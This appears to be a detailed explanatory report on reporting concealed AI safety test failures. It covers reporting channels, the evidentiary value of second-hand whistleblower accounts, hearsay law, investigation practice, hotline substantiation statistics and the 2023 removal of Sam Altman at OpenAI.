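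The argument against reporting concealment internally is that the report warns the people responsible. Bonta's complaint that OpenAI left his questions unanswered, if true, is another reason to skip the company, because a company that is slow to answer a state attorney general is unlikely to be more forthcoming with one of its own engineers.

New York's exceptions seem about right. Most errors can go to the company first, but an employee with good reason to expect a cover-up can skip that step. Allegations of concealed misconduct will often qualify, because past concealment is a reason to expect more. However, the employee may later have to convince a court that this expectation was reasonable. California avoids that dispute by letting employees choose where to report first, and it would be a mistake to give up that choice to get fewer weak tips.

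### Where the invented case goes

The ex-colleague should tell California's attorney general that the company published a misleading risk report and left out an assessment result that SB 53 required it to summarize. He should give the date of the test, the name of the safeguard and the location of the logs. He can call the hotline without giving his name, but those details may identify him to the company if investigators repeat them.

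If the company also sells the model in the EU, he can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Developers that signed the Code of Practice must give the office a report on each model's safety, so its staff may have one to compare with his account. He should get advice before relying on California law to protect a report to a foreign authority.

The OES is the wrong recipient because a safeguard that fails a test without harming anyone is not a critical safety incident. The SEC would be relevant only if the test result contradicted something the company had told investors.

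The woman can use the attorney general's online form, and should say that she did not see the test herself. It is less certain that she can use the EU tool, because she learned of the test only after leaving. She can use the AI Office's complaints form if she gives her name. Before she sends anything, she should ask her ex-colleague whether she may name him, because the attorney general's staff will want to speak to him and she can't promise him that the company will never find out.

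## When second-hand information counts

The woman in the hypothetical case has only one message. It could be enough for the attorney general to request the test logs, but hardly enough to win a lawsuit against the company. American law generally requires stronger evidence as the consequences for the accused become more serious, and the rules against hearsay apply in full only at trial.

| Stage | What the law requires | Is a colleague's word enough? |
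|---|---|---|
| Protecting the reporter | A reasonable belief in the allegation | Often, if the colleague was in a position to know |
| Opening an investigation | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Issuing a search warrant | A fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | Seldom, unless police can confirm part of it |
| Deciding a federal agency case | Substantial evidence | Sometimes, if it is reliable and the other side could question the colleague |
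| Winning a civil trial | Admissible evidence that the claim is more likely true than not | Only if a hearsay rule lets it in, and then rarely by itself |

An authority may look into a rumor even if the law would not protect the employee who passed it on. In practice, an authority with few staff will often want more evidence than the law requires before it investigates.

### How sure a reporter has to be

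California protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. Neither section 1102.5 nor FindLaw's text of section 1107.1 requires them to have seen the misconduct. Courts that apply similar standards usually ask whether the employee honestly believed the allegation and whether a reasonable person with the same information could have believed it.

In *Lachance v. White* (1999), a case about a federal employee, an appeals court also considered facts the employee could readily have found out. A California court need not follow that decision. If it did, an engineer who was allowed to open the test results but repeated a rumor without looking at them would be in a weaker position than a colleague without access.

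The reporter's source matters a great deal. Hearing from the engineer who ran a test that it failed probably gives someone reasonable cause to believe it, but hearing a rumor that the tests went badly probably doesn't.

OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who have a "reasonable belief" that misconduct "may have occurred". On paper this is slightly more generous than California's standard, because an employee can reasonably think that something may have happened without believing that it did. The policy treats a report as bad faith if the reporter knows it is false or misleading, but it is less clear about a careless employee who sincerely repeats a baseless story. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said they protect reports made in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. An employee who relies on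 these company promises may still have to meet the legal standard in court.

### Rumors and hearsay in the EU directive

Article 6 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects people who had "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true when they reported it. Article 5 defines that information to include "reasonable suspicions" about breaches and about attempts to conceal them. Recital 43, in the preamble, seems at first to conflict with these articles because it states that protection should not apply to "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay".

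The recital is best read as excluding second-hand information only when it is unsubstantiated, although a company lawyer could argue that it excludes everything a reporter heard from someone else. The word "unsubstantiated" most naturally applies to the hearsay as well as the rumors. The preceding sentence also supports protection for people who have no "positive evidence" but raise reasonable suspicions, many of which begin with something a colleague said.

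A recital also has less legal force than an article. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. The articles do not require first-hand knowledge, so recital 43 is better understood as describing reports that would fail Article 6 anyway, because nobody could reasonably believe them on so little information.

Suppose an employee in Dublin hears a rumor in the canteen that "safety buried some results". If she asks the speaker how he knows, and he says he ran the test on Tuesday and saw the result disappear from the draft report on Friday, she has a reasonable suspicion, even though she has no documents and has seen nothing herself.

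She would also keep her protection if he turned out to be wrong. According to recital 32, reporters who make an honest mistake are still protected, and their motives are irrelevant. Someone who knowingly reports false information is not protected and may have to pay compensation.

### What the SEC accepts in a tip

The SEC pays rewards only for "original information", which must come from the whistleblower's "independent knowledge" or "independent analysis". Independent knowledge can be second-hand. Rule 21F-4, which the agency adopted in 2011, defines it as factual information that the whistleblower did not get from publicly available sources. People can acquire it through their experiences, observations or communications, so information from a conversation over dinner can qualify.

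The American Bar Association had urged the SEC to require first-hand knowledge. It doubted the reliability of second-hand information and feared that rewards would encourage people to report rumors. It also worried that someone barred from a reward could pass the information to a friend, who would then claim it. The SEC replied that a first-hand rule could deprive it of valuable tips from people who were not involved in the misconduct but learned of it through their "observations, relationships, or personal diligence".

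The SEC chose to filter out rumors at a later stage. A tip earns a reward only if it is specific, credible and timely enough to make the staff open an investigation, or if it contributes significantly to a successful case. The SEC's form also requires whistleblowers to state, under penalty of perjury, how they obtained the information. Requiring this disclosure seems a better safeguard than banning second-hand tips, since officials can judge such a tip fairly well if they know it is second-hand.

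The rule also limits tips passed through a friend. Company lawyers, compliance staff and outside auditors usually cannot claim independent knowledge of what they learn in those roles, and neither can someone who heard it from them. If the omission in the invented case misled investors, the woman could base a tip on what an engineer told her, but normally not on what the company's lawyer told her.

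Congress had made a similar choice in 2010, when it amended the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government. Before then, people whose allegations were already public needed "direct and independent knowledge" to sue, and courts generally took "direct" to mean first-hand. Congress removed "direct" and instead required knowledge that is independent and materially adds to what is public.

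### The 2019 dispute over first-hand knowledge

The best-known U.S. argument about second-hand reports began with a complaint against President Trump. On August 12, 2019, a member of the intelligence community told its inspector general, Michael Atkinson, that Trump had urged Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Joe Biden and his son. The complainant had not listened to the call.

The statute did not require complainants to have first-hand information, although the information sheet that Atkinson's office gave them appeared to. The sheet stated that he needed "reliable, first-hand information" to find a complaint credible and could not forward one based on second-hand knowledge. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Statement on Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2019) explained that the office could not add conditions that were not in the law, and that it had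 replaced forms and guidance that people could misread.

The complainant had used the old form and ticked both the box for personal knowledge and the box for information from other employees, though to critics the new form looked like changing the rules to fit the complaint. The inspector general had 14 days to decide whether the complaint "appeared credible". He found that it did, partly because the complainant had authorized access to the sources and expertise in the subject. According to Colorado Politics' *Whistleblower contacted Democrats before filing Trump complaint that led to first impeachment* (2026), he also relied on a witness who had reviewed official records of the call.

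The dispute revived in April 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released interviews and testimony from the inquiry. Her office objected in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026) that Atkinson had interviewed only four people and had no first-hand evidence. It also accused the complainant of political bias and of hiding earlier contact with Democratic congressional staff. Such accusations are reasons to check an account carefully, but they would apply equally to someone who had heard the whole call.

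Gabbard's office made a more serious criticism of the inquiry, which was that Atkinson knew a record of the call existed and never asked for it. An investigator who receives a second-hand account of a document should normally try to get the document. In Atkinson's defence, he was deciding only whether the complaint appeared credible, and he told Congress that he had not investigated whether the alleged acts took place. The White House's record of the call, published that September, showed that Trump had asked for the investigation. Whether the request was improper remained in dispute, and the Senate acquitted Trump.

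The Justice Department advised that the call did not relate to an intelligence activity and so was not an "urgent concern" under the statute. Its objection had nothing to do with hearsay. Congress later gave the inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) explains. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *IC Whistleblower Protection Act Disclosure Form* (2024) has no question about whether the complainant's knowledge is first-hand.

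Senator Grassley, the Republican behind the AI whistleblower bill, took a middle position at the time. Axios' *Chuck Grassley calls for whistleblower's identity to be protected* (2019) quotes him as saying that the difference between first- and second-hand knowledge is not a legal one, but that second-hand complaints require "additional leg work". Two weeks later, he added in *Prepared Floor Remarks by U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* that hearsay still affects the strength of an allegation.

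### Should reporters need first-hand knowledge?

An episode at OpenAI shows why someone might want such a rule. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, sent its independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The board dismissed Altman that November and reinstated him within days. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that he got most or all of the memo's screenshots from one colleague, Mira Murati (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

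Sutskever heard one claim, about Altman's previous job, from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. He did not check it with that executive. The memo also covered whether GPT-4 Turbo should go through a deployment safety board. It described Jason Kwon's opinion on the matter, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

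This does not show that the memo's claims were false, and Sutskever testified that he had not learned facts that changed his view. But he also called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", and he thought the board's process had been rushed. The memo was a reasonable basis for questioning Kwon and others, but a much weaker one for dismissing a chief executive.

Second-hand reports can also be fabricated or double-counted. A malicious reporter takes less risk inventing a conversation than forging a document, because even a real source might deny the conversation. If five employees heard about a failed test from the same engineer, an investigator who doesn't ask where each of them heard it may treat their accounts as independent corroboration.

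The argument against requiring first-hand knowledge is that successful concealment leaves few direct witnesses. In the invented case, perhaps three people ran the test and two others removed it from the risk report. The first three may fear for their jobs, and the other two have an obvious reason to keep quiet. Allowing only these five to report would protect the cover-up. It would also tempt everyone else to open files they have no right to see, so they could claim first-hand knowledge.

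On balance, it makes more sense to accept second-hand reports and require the people who make them to explain how they know. How often such reports prove true matters, but so does the harm a mistake would do. Checking a false tip may take an investigator a few days, while acting on it could end an innocent person's career.

### Subpoenas, warrants and injunctions

American authorities need very little evidence to begin an inquiry. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or simply to satisfy itself that nobody is breaking the law. California's Supreme Court followed this reasoning in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). A subpoena from the state's attorney general must concern a matter he may investigate, ask for relevant material and be reasonably specific, but he does not have to prove a violation first.

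A search warrant requires probable cause, and *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) is the leading case on when second-hand information can establish it. Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs. According to the letter, the wife would drive to Florida on May 3, and the husband would fly down a few days later and drive the car back, full of drugs. Officers established that he flew to Florida, stayed in a room registered in his wife's name and started driving north the next morning. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

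Earlier decisions had required the police to show separately that an informant was truthful and how he knew what he reported, and the letter alone showed neither. The Supreme Court abandoned that rigid test and asked whether all the circumstances together created a fair probability that a search would find evidence of a crime. Here they did, because someone who could predict the couple's unusual travel plans probably also had inside information about the drugs.

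Details make a second-hand report more credible only if an outsider wouldn't know them. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. He was, but the Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because anyone could have seen the shirt. In a report about an AI company, the internal name of an unpublished test is better evidence of inside knowledge than a model's launch date, which an outsider could know.

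A warrant is unlikely in the invented case because SB 53's penalties are civil. A warrant would become relevant only if the deception also looked like a crime, such as fraud.

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code uses "reasonable cause" both for a covered employee's report and for an injunction against retaliation. Reasonable cause will usually be harder to show for the injunction. The employee has to assess the allegation on their own, with whatever information is available, while the judge can also hear the company's side and will expect sworn statements from people who know the facts.

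### Agency decisions

Agencies that decide cases often use hearsay, but they look closely at its quality. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the US government had denied disability benefits to a man who said a back injury prevented him from working. It relied heavily on written reports by doctors who did not testify. The Supreme Court held that the reports could amount to "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The doctors had examined the man themselves, their findings were consistent, and he had not used his right to subpoena them for questioning.

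A message from an AI engineer would be weaker evidence than those reports if the agency kept his name secret, because the company couldn't ask him what he saw and the agency might not know whether he had seen anything.

California is stricter about hearsay in formal hearings under its Administrative Procedure Act. Hearsay can supplement or explain other evidence, but if the other side objects in time, it cannot support a finding by itself unless it would also be admissible in court. An agency could use the engineer's message to help interpret an ambiguous log, but not as a substitute for a missing log.

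The European Commission has more freedom when it decides whether to fine a company. In *Dalmine v Commission* (2007), a cartel case, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the main test for evidence is its reliability, and that the Commission may use a document from a source it keeps anonymous. The same approach would probably apply to fines under the AI Act, but an unsupported message would still be weak evidence.

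### Hearsay at trial

Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay as an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true. According to the drafting committee's note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), a witness's testimony depends on perception, memory and narration. Lawyers can test all three by questioning the witness. If the woman testifies about the message, they can ask whether she remembers it correctly, but she can't tell them how the engineers scored the test or whether her ex-colleague misread the result.

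Whether a second-hand statement is hearsay also depends on what it is used to prove. If the company dismisses the ex-colleague for a report he based on a teammate's message, and he sues for retaliation, he could use that message to show why he believed the allegation. This would not be hearsay, because his belief could be reasonable even if the teammate was wrong.

Federal courts also admit many statements that would otherwise count as hearsay. Three rules are particularly relevant to reports from AI companies:

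- **Rule 801(d)(2)(D)** lets a party use a statement against a company if the company's employee made it about a matter within the scope of their job, while they still worked there.
- **Rule 803(6)** admits business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. Keeping such records must also be a regular practice of the business. The other side can still object that the source or the method was untrustworthy.
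- **Rule 805** deals with hearsay inside hearsay. If a statement repeats another one, each needs its own route into evidence.

The employee rule replaced a much narrower one. The treatise chapter *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver who admits after a crash that he had been drinking. Many older cases kept such an admission out of a lawsuit against the employer because the company had not authorized the driver to speak for it. The federal rule admits the statement if it was about his driving and he made it while he still had the job.

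*Gossiping Agents* (2013), an article in the American Bar Association's journal *Litigation*, examines what happens when employees repeat things they only heard. Rule 602 requires witnesses to have personal knowledge, which seems to conflict with the more liberal rule for admitting employees' statements against their employer. Two decisions by the same federal appeals court suggest that it matters whether the employee makes the claim his own or only passes on someone else's words. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), a man who looked after a wolf for a research center wrote a note stating that she had bitten a child. He hadn't seen it happen, but the court allowed the note as evidence against the center. In *Cedeck v. Hamiltonian Federal Savings* (1977), the court rejected a manager's account of what an unidentified person had told him.

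### The ex-colleague's message in court

A federal court could probably admit the ex-colleague's message against the company if he ran the test himself and still worked there when he wrote that the safeguard had failed, even though he was writing to a friend without permission. Whoever offered the message would also need other evidence of his job, such as a personnel record, because the message cannot prove that by itself.

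If he wrote "the cyber team told me it failed", the message would contain two statements. His own might qualify if his job included following that team's results. The cyber team's statement would need its own exception. A court could admit it under the same employee rule if someone can identify the person who told him and show that they were describing their own work. If he had only heard it from somebody at lunch, a court would probably exclude the message.

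The employee rule also requires that the statement be made while the speaker still works for the company. If he had resigned on Friday and sent the message on Monday, the rule would not apply, even if he was describing a test he had run the week before. For the same reason, a lawyer couldn't use the rule to introduce what the woman says now about the company she has left. Both could still testify about what they saw while they worked there.

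These are federal rules, but the attorney general would normally bring an SB 53 case in a California court. Section 1222 of the state's Evidence Code is closer to the old law on truck drivers, because it generally admits an employee's statement against a company only if the company authorized the employee to speak for it on the subject. A vice-president might have that authority, but an engineer messaging a friend almost certainly would not. The engineer's message could therefore be admissible in a federal securities case but inadmissible in the state case about the same omission.

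The ex-colleague might also change his story and testify, perhaps under pressure from his employer, that the safeguard passed. In federal court, his earlier message could once have been used only to cast doubt on that testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) called the old exemption for such statements "very limited". An earlier statement counted as proof only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, in a setting such as a trial or deposition.

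The Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* remove that restriction effective December 1, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that a testifying witness's earlier inconsistent statements can then serve as proof of what they assert. California already had a similar rule. In federal or California court, his message could help prove the failure if he later denied it, but anything in it that he had only heard from others would still need its own hearsay exception.

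The test logs would be much better evidence than the message. If engineers routinely recorded results as they ran tests, the logs should qualify as business records. If a computer generated the logs automatically, they may not be hearsay, since no person made the statement. Someone would still have to show that the system worked properly, which could be difficult if another AI model had graded the answers. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has proposed Rule 707 to regulate machine-generated evidence.

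The attorney general would ideally have both the logs and the ex-colleague as a witness. If the ex-colleague ran the test and is willing to testify, he can describe what he saw and answer the company's questions, and nobody needs the message to prove that the safeguard failed. The message could still be useful if the company accused him of inventing the story after a dispute with his manager, because a message he sent before the dispute would show that he was already saying the same thing.

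## How to judge and investigate a report

Anyone investigating the allegation in the invented case has to find out whether the safeguard failed, whether the failure still mattered when the company released the model, and who left it out of the risk report. The ex-colleague's message is relevant mainly to the first question. A compliance officer, a law firm and a state investigator would investigate in much the same way, but only the state investigator could compel anyone to cooperate.

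### From the first account to written findings

A sound investigation usually follows this order:

1. Write down separately what the reporter saw, what other people told them and what they inferred. The woman saw a message. Her ex-colleague told her that the safeguard had failed and that the company left this out of its report. If she adds that executives hid the result on purpose, that is her inference.
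2. Preserve logs, drafts and messages before the accused learn of the report. Many workplace chat systems delete old messages automatically, so someone has to switch that off, and someone who doesn't work for the accused should keep the copies.
3. Trace each claim to the first person who could have known it. That means asking the ex-colleague whether he ran the test, read the result or heard about it over lunch.
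4. Work out which documents would exist if the claim were true, and look for them. Then do the same for the innocent explanation, such as a second test that the safeguard passed.
5. Put the evidence to the accused and hear their answer before reaching a conclusion.
6. Write down a finding on each claim, with the evidence for it, and list the claims that remain open.

Tracing claims to their source matters because doubts tend to get lost in retelling. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) propose that word of mouth preserves claims but drops information about their reliability, and they tested this in online experiments. An engineer might say that the safeguard failed one run out of three and that the scoring looked faulty. Two conversations later, people may hear just that the safeguard failed, and only the engineer can supply the missing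 details.

The second and fifth steps partly conflict. Fairness requires the investigator to tell the accused what the allegation is, but an accused person who knows about it can delete evidence. Inside a company the conflict can be brief, because the IT department can copy a shared drive overnight. A state authority has more trouble, because the company often first learns of the matter from its subpoena. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, but this deters people only if they think someone will notice that records are missing.

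### Records that can settle the claim

AI companies run their safety tests on computers and write up and approve the results in shared documents, so a hidden test should leave more traces than, say, a manager's spoken threat.

| Record | What it can settle | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation logs | Whether the test ran, on which version of the model, and the score | The version that failed may not be the one the company released |
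| Drafts of the risk report, with their edit history | Whether the failure was ever in the text, who deleted it and when | Someone may have edited a private copy |
| Release approvals | What the people who approved the release had in front of them | A signature doesn't prove that they read the annex |
| Messages and meeting notes | What people understood at the time | Jokes, shorthand and decisions made by phone |
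| Access records | Who opened the test result | Opening a file isn't the same as reading it |

These records are most useful in combination. Suppose the log shows a failure on March 3, the edit history shows a manager deleting the paragraph about it on March 9, and the executives approved the release on March 12 after seeing only the final text. This sequence suggests that the manager hid the failure, but the deletion may have been ordinary editing if engineers had repaired the safeguard and it had passed a new test on March 8. The manager should be able to point to the log of that second test, and the explanation is much weaker if nobody can find one.

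An investigator may also be able to rerun the test if the company kept that version of the model, the safeguard and the test questions. A model's answers vary between runs, so a rerun might not settle a borderline result, but a safeguard that let through 30 of 100 dangerous requests in March should let through roughly as many in June.

### How often reports prove correct

The best data on second-hand reports come from company hotlines. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a study by the accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They used data from the hotline provider NAVEX on more than two million reports to over 1,000 listed American companies between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. If they substantiated 40 of every 100 first-hand reports, for example,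 they would substantiate about 59 of every 100 second-hand ones.

Stubben and Welch suggest two reasons. People with first-hand knowledge of serious misconduct may have taken part in it and be afraid to come forward. People also make petty complaints mostly on their own behalf. For example, an employee may report a colleague for moving his stapler, but hardly anyone reports the theft of someone else's stapler.

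The result supports hearsay less than it seems to. Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019) explains that "second-hand" also included people who found evidence by accident without witnessing the act. An engineer who came across the deleted paragraph in an old draft would count as a second-hand reporter, although she would have much better evidence than a rumor. Second-hand reports were also disproportionately about accounting and business integrity, while first-hand ones were more often about harassment and discrimination. A false invoice is usually easier to prove than a remark between two people in an office, and statistical controls may not fully remove that difference.

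Part of the gap in substantiation rates may reflect whom managers trust. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) followed up the hotline data with experiments. The results suggest that managers suspect first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest, but assume that people pass on only legitimate concerns about others. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) describes second-hand reports from the same period as nearly twice as likely to be substantiated.

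Companies that received more second-hand reports tended to have fewer lawsuits and government fines, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog article. This finding depends less on managers' opinions, because managers don't decide how often outsiders sue them. It is some evidence that the reports contained useful information, but it is only a correlation. The same caution applies to Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which AIWI cites in favour of internal channels.

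NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* draws on 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. At the median organization, investigators substantiated 50% of allegations from named reporters and 34% of anonymous ones. Investigators can question named reporters more easily, so the gap doesn't prove that anonymous reporters are less honest. At the median organization, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. Anonymous reporters can probably make themselves much more credible by checking the system for messages.

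NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if it was even partly correct, and its substantiation rate excludes cases that closed for lack of information. Excluding those cases could inflate the rate for anonymous reports in particular. If 30 of 100 anonymous reports were too vague to decide and investigators substantiated 34% of the rest, the rate for all 100 would be about 24%.

Whether management substantiated a report is an imperfect measure of whether it was true, because managers are judging their own company. They may lack the skill to check the report or have reasons not to believe it. In the NAVEX data, the share of accounting reports that organizations substantiated fell from 61% to 46% in one year, and reporters can hardly have become that much less truthful in that time. Organizations substantiated only 16% of retaliation complaints, perhaps because most were mistaken, or perhaps because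 companies dislike finding that they punished someone for speaking up. The reporter's identity may also matter. *Reject or Protect?*, a study of reports of workplace abuse, argues that when there is little corroboration, people are less likely to act on a woman's report than on a man's.

None of these figures are specific to AI companies. Retail is the largest industry in NAVEX's database, and the database's 24 risk categories don't include AI safety. The studies are a good reason not to dismiss a second-hand report about a hidden test, but they don't show how likely it is to be true.

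### How far one report should change an investigator's mind

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how to combine a report with what an investigator believed beforehand. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a claim like the one in the invented case is true in 100 of 1,000 similar situations, a prior probability of 10%. Suppose also that an engineer in a position to know would make this report in half of the situations where the claim is true and in a tenth of those where it is false. The report is then five times as likely if the claim is true. Across the 1,000 situations, the investigator would receive 50 correct reports and 90 mistaken ones, so a given report has a 50 in 140 chance of being correct, or about 36%.

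The same calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

The old odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by five gives 5 to 9, which is again about 36%. If a second engineer saw the failure independently and her report is equally strong, the odds become 25 to 9, or about 74%. Someone who repeats what the first engineer said adds no evidence, because they would repeat it whether or not he was right.

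The woman in the invented case is in that last position. If she and her ex-colleague both write to the attorney general, he has two letters but only one witness. Even people with first-hand knowledge may not be independent of each other, since two engineers who read the same faulty dashboard will make the same mistake.

Records can change the odds much more than another witness can. Suppose the claim starts with a 36% probability of being true, and the log would show a failure 90% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Finding the failure in the log raises the probability to about 91%, and finding a clean log lowers it to about 6%. But if half of the people who hide a failed test would also alter the log, a clean log lowers the probability only to about 24%. A clean log is strong evidence for the accused only if they had no chance to alter it, so it is important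 to copy the logs early.

In practice the prior is the hardest number to choose. Using NAVEX's overall substantiation rate of 44% would count the report twice, because that rate describes cases that have already been reported and investigated. The number of reports a company receives is no better guide, since *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) argues that more reports don't necessarily mean more problems. An investigator who can't defend any particular prior should try several. At a prior of 2%, the first engineer's report raises the probability to only about 9%, but that could still justify asking for one log if the safeguard was meant to stop bioweapons.

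### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 based partly on second-hand evidence. The board then had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). When he shared his concerns with the independent directors, they asked for supporting screenshots. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that the request most likely came from D'Angelo (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He responded with the 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He sent the Altman memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.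 He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted Altman out, and Brockman lost his seat on the board. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the board's actions and signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return. Fortune (2026) reports that he later testified he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

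Sutskever was unusually frank in his testimony about his sources. His memo included claims he had not checked with the executives they concerned, including that Brockman had essentially been fired from an earlier job at the payments company Stripe. Sutskever heard this from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and never asked Brockman about it. He testified that "It didn't occur to me" and that he "fully believed" what Murati told him. However, he hadn't presented the memo as a finished investigation, and it suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including the research executive Bob McGrew.

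To check the memo's claim about GPT-4 Turbo, the directors could probably have found out in an afternoon, from the deployment safety board's records, whether the board had reviewed the model. They would have needed interviews or messages to find out what Altman had told Murati about this.

### What the WilmerHale review left open

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine his removal. Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. OpenAI announced the results on March 8, 2024, saying that the lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers concluded that the old board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate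 removal". They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond to their concerns. OpenAI put Altman back on the board the day it announced the results.

The review had far better access to evidence than the directors had in November, but OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't see which of the memo's claims the lawyers tested or what they found about GPT-4 Turbo. The two directors in charge had also joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and they would have had to undo part of that agreement if the findings went against him. The published conclusions mainly concern the old board's reasons and powers. A board can remove a chief executive for reasons unrelated to safety even if he did mislead someone about a safety review, and conduct that doesn't "mandate" dismissal may still be dishonest.

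### Two readings of what went wrong

On one reading, the directors acted on too little evidence. They relied on a memo based largely on one colleague's material, didn't put its claims to the accused and brought in no outside investigator. Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. He was also in effect both complainant and judge, since he cast one of the four votes to remove Altman. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman has criticized how the board handled his removal, attributes the conflict to "misunderstandings" and denies trying to deceive the directors.

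The other reading is that the directors had good reasons but carried out the decision badly. According to Fortune, Toner testified that no single event caused the removal, and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She had experienced some of this directly. In a 2024 podcast, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the directors already distrusted Altman because of how he had treated them, they may not have needed proof of every detail in the memo. Their mistake would then have been to surprise the staff and Microsoft with a decision they wouldn't explain.

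The testimony in the 2026 trial gives the second reading limited support. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her sworn, first-hand account is better evidence than Sutskever's version of it, but she was also the memo's main source, so she can't serve as a second witness for the same claims. The directors' own dealings with Altman are more independent evidence.

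Both readings are probably partly right. The directors had grounds for distrust that didn't depend on the memo, but they hadn't properly tested its specific accusations. They also had reason to hurry, because an announced inquiry would have given a powerful chief executive time to organize against them. But a short confidential inquiry was still possible. A lawyer could have interviewed Murati and McGrew and obtained the safety board's papers before the vote, and Altman could have answered the main points at the meeting. This might not have changed the vote, but the directors would have had something specific to tell 700 angry employees on Monday.

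### When the accused runs the company

An investigation of senior leaders should report to directors who neither made the accusation nor face it. Those directors should choose a law firm that doesn't depend on management for other work, and set the investigation's scope in writing, including what the firm may publish. Someone on the investigating team has to be able to read an evaluation log. If the accused controls the board, or no director is independent enough, a public authority should investigate instead.

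In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing functions could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. One of the four also said its function included AI experts. No outsider has been able to check whether investigators use these powers in practice. At OpenAI, an investigator's formal independence also matters less if the investigator must still agree on the outcome with a manager.

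A permanent internal audit team might be more reliable than directors who have to find a law firm in the middle of a crisis, partly because it would already know which records the company keeps. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board and could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett warns that such a team is only as good as its members' ability to recognize bad practice, and that senior management can capture it. An audit chief, for example, would be poorly placed to investigate a chief executive who sets their bonus.

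Employees should also know whom the investigators represent. A law firm hired by the board represents the company, and the company decides whether to keep an interview confidential or share its contents with prosecutors. An employee who may have helped to hide a test result needs their own lawyer before the interview.

### Escrow and expert advice

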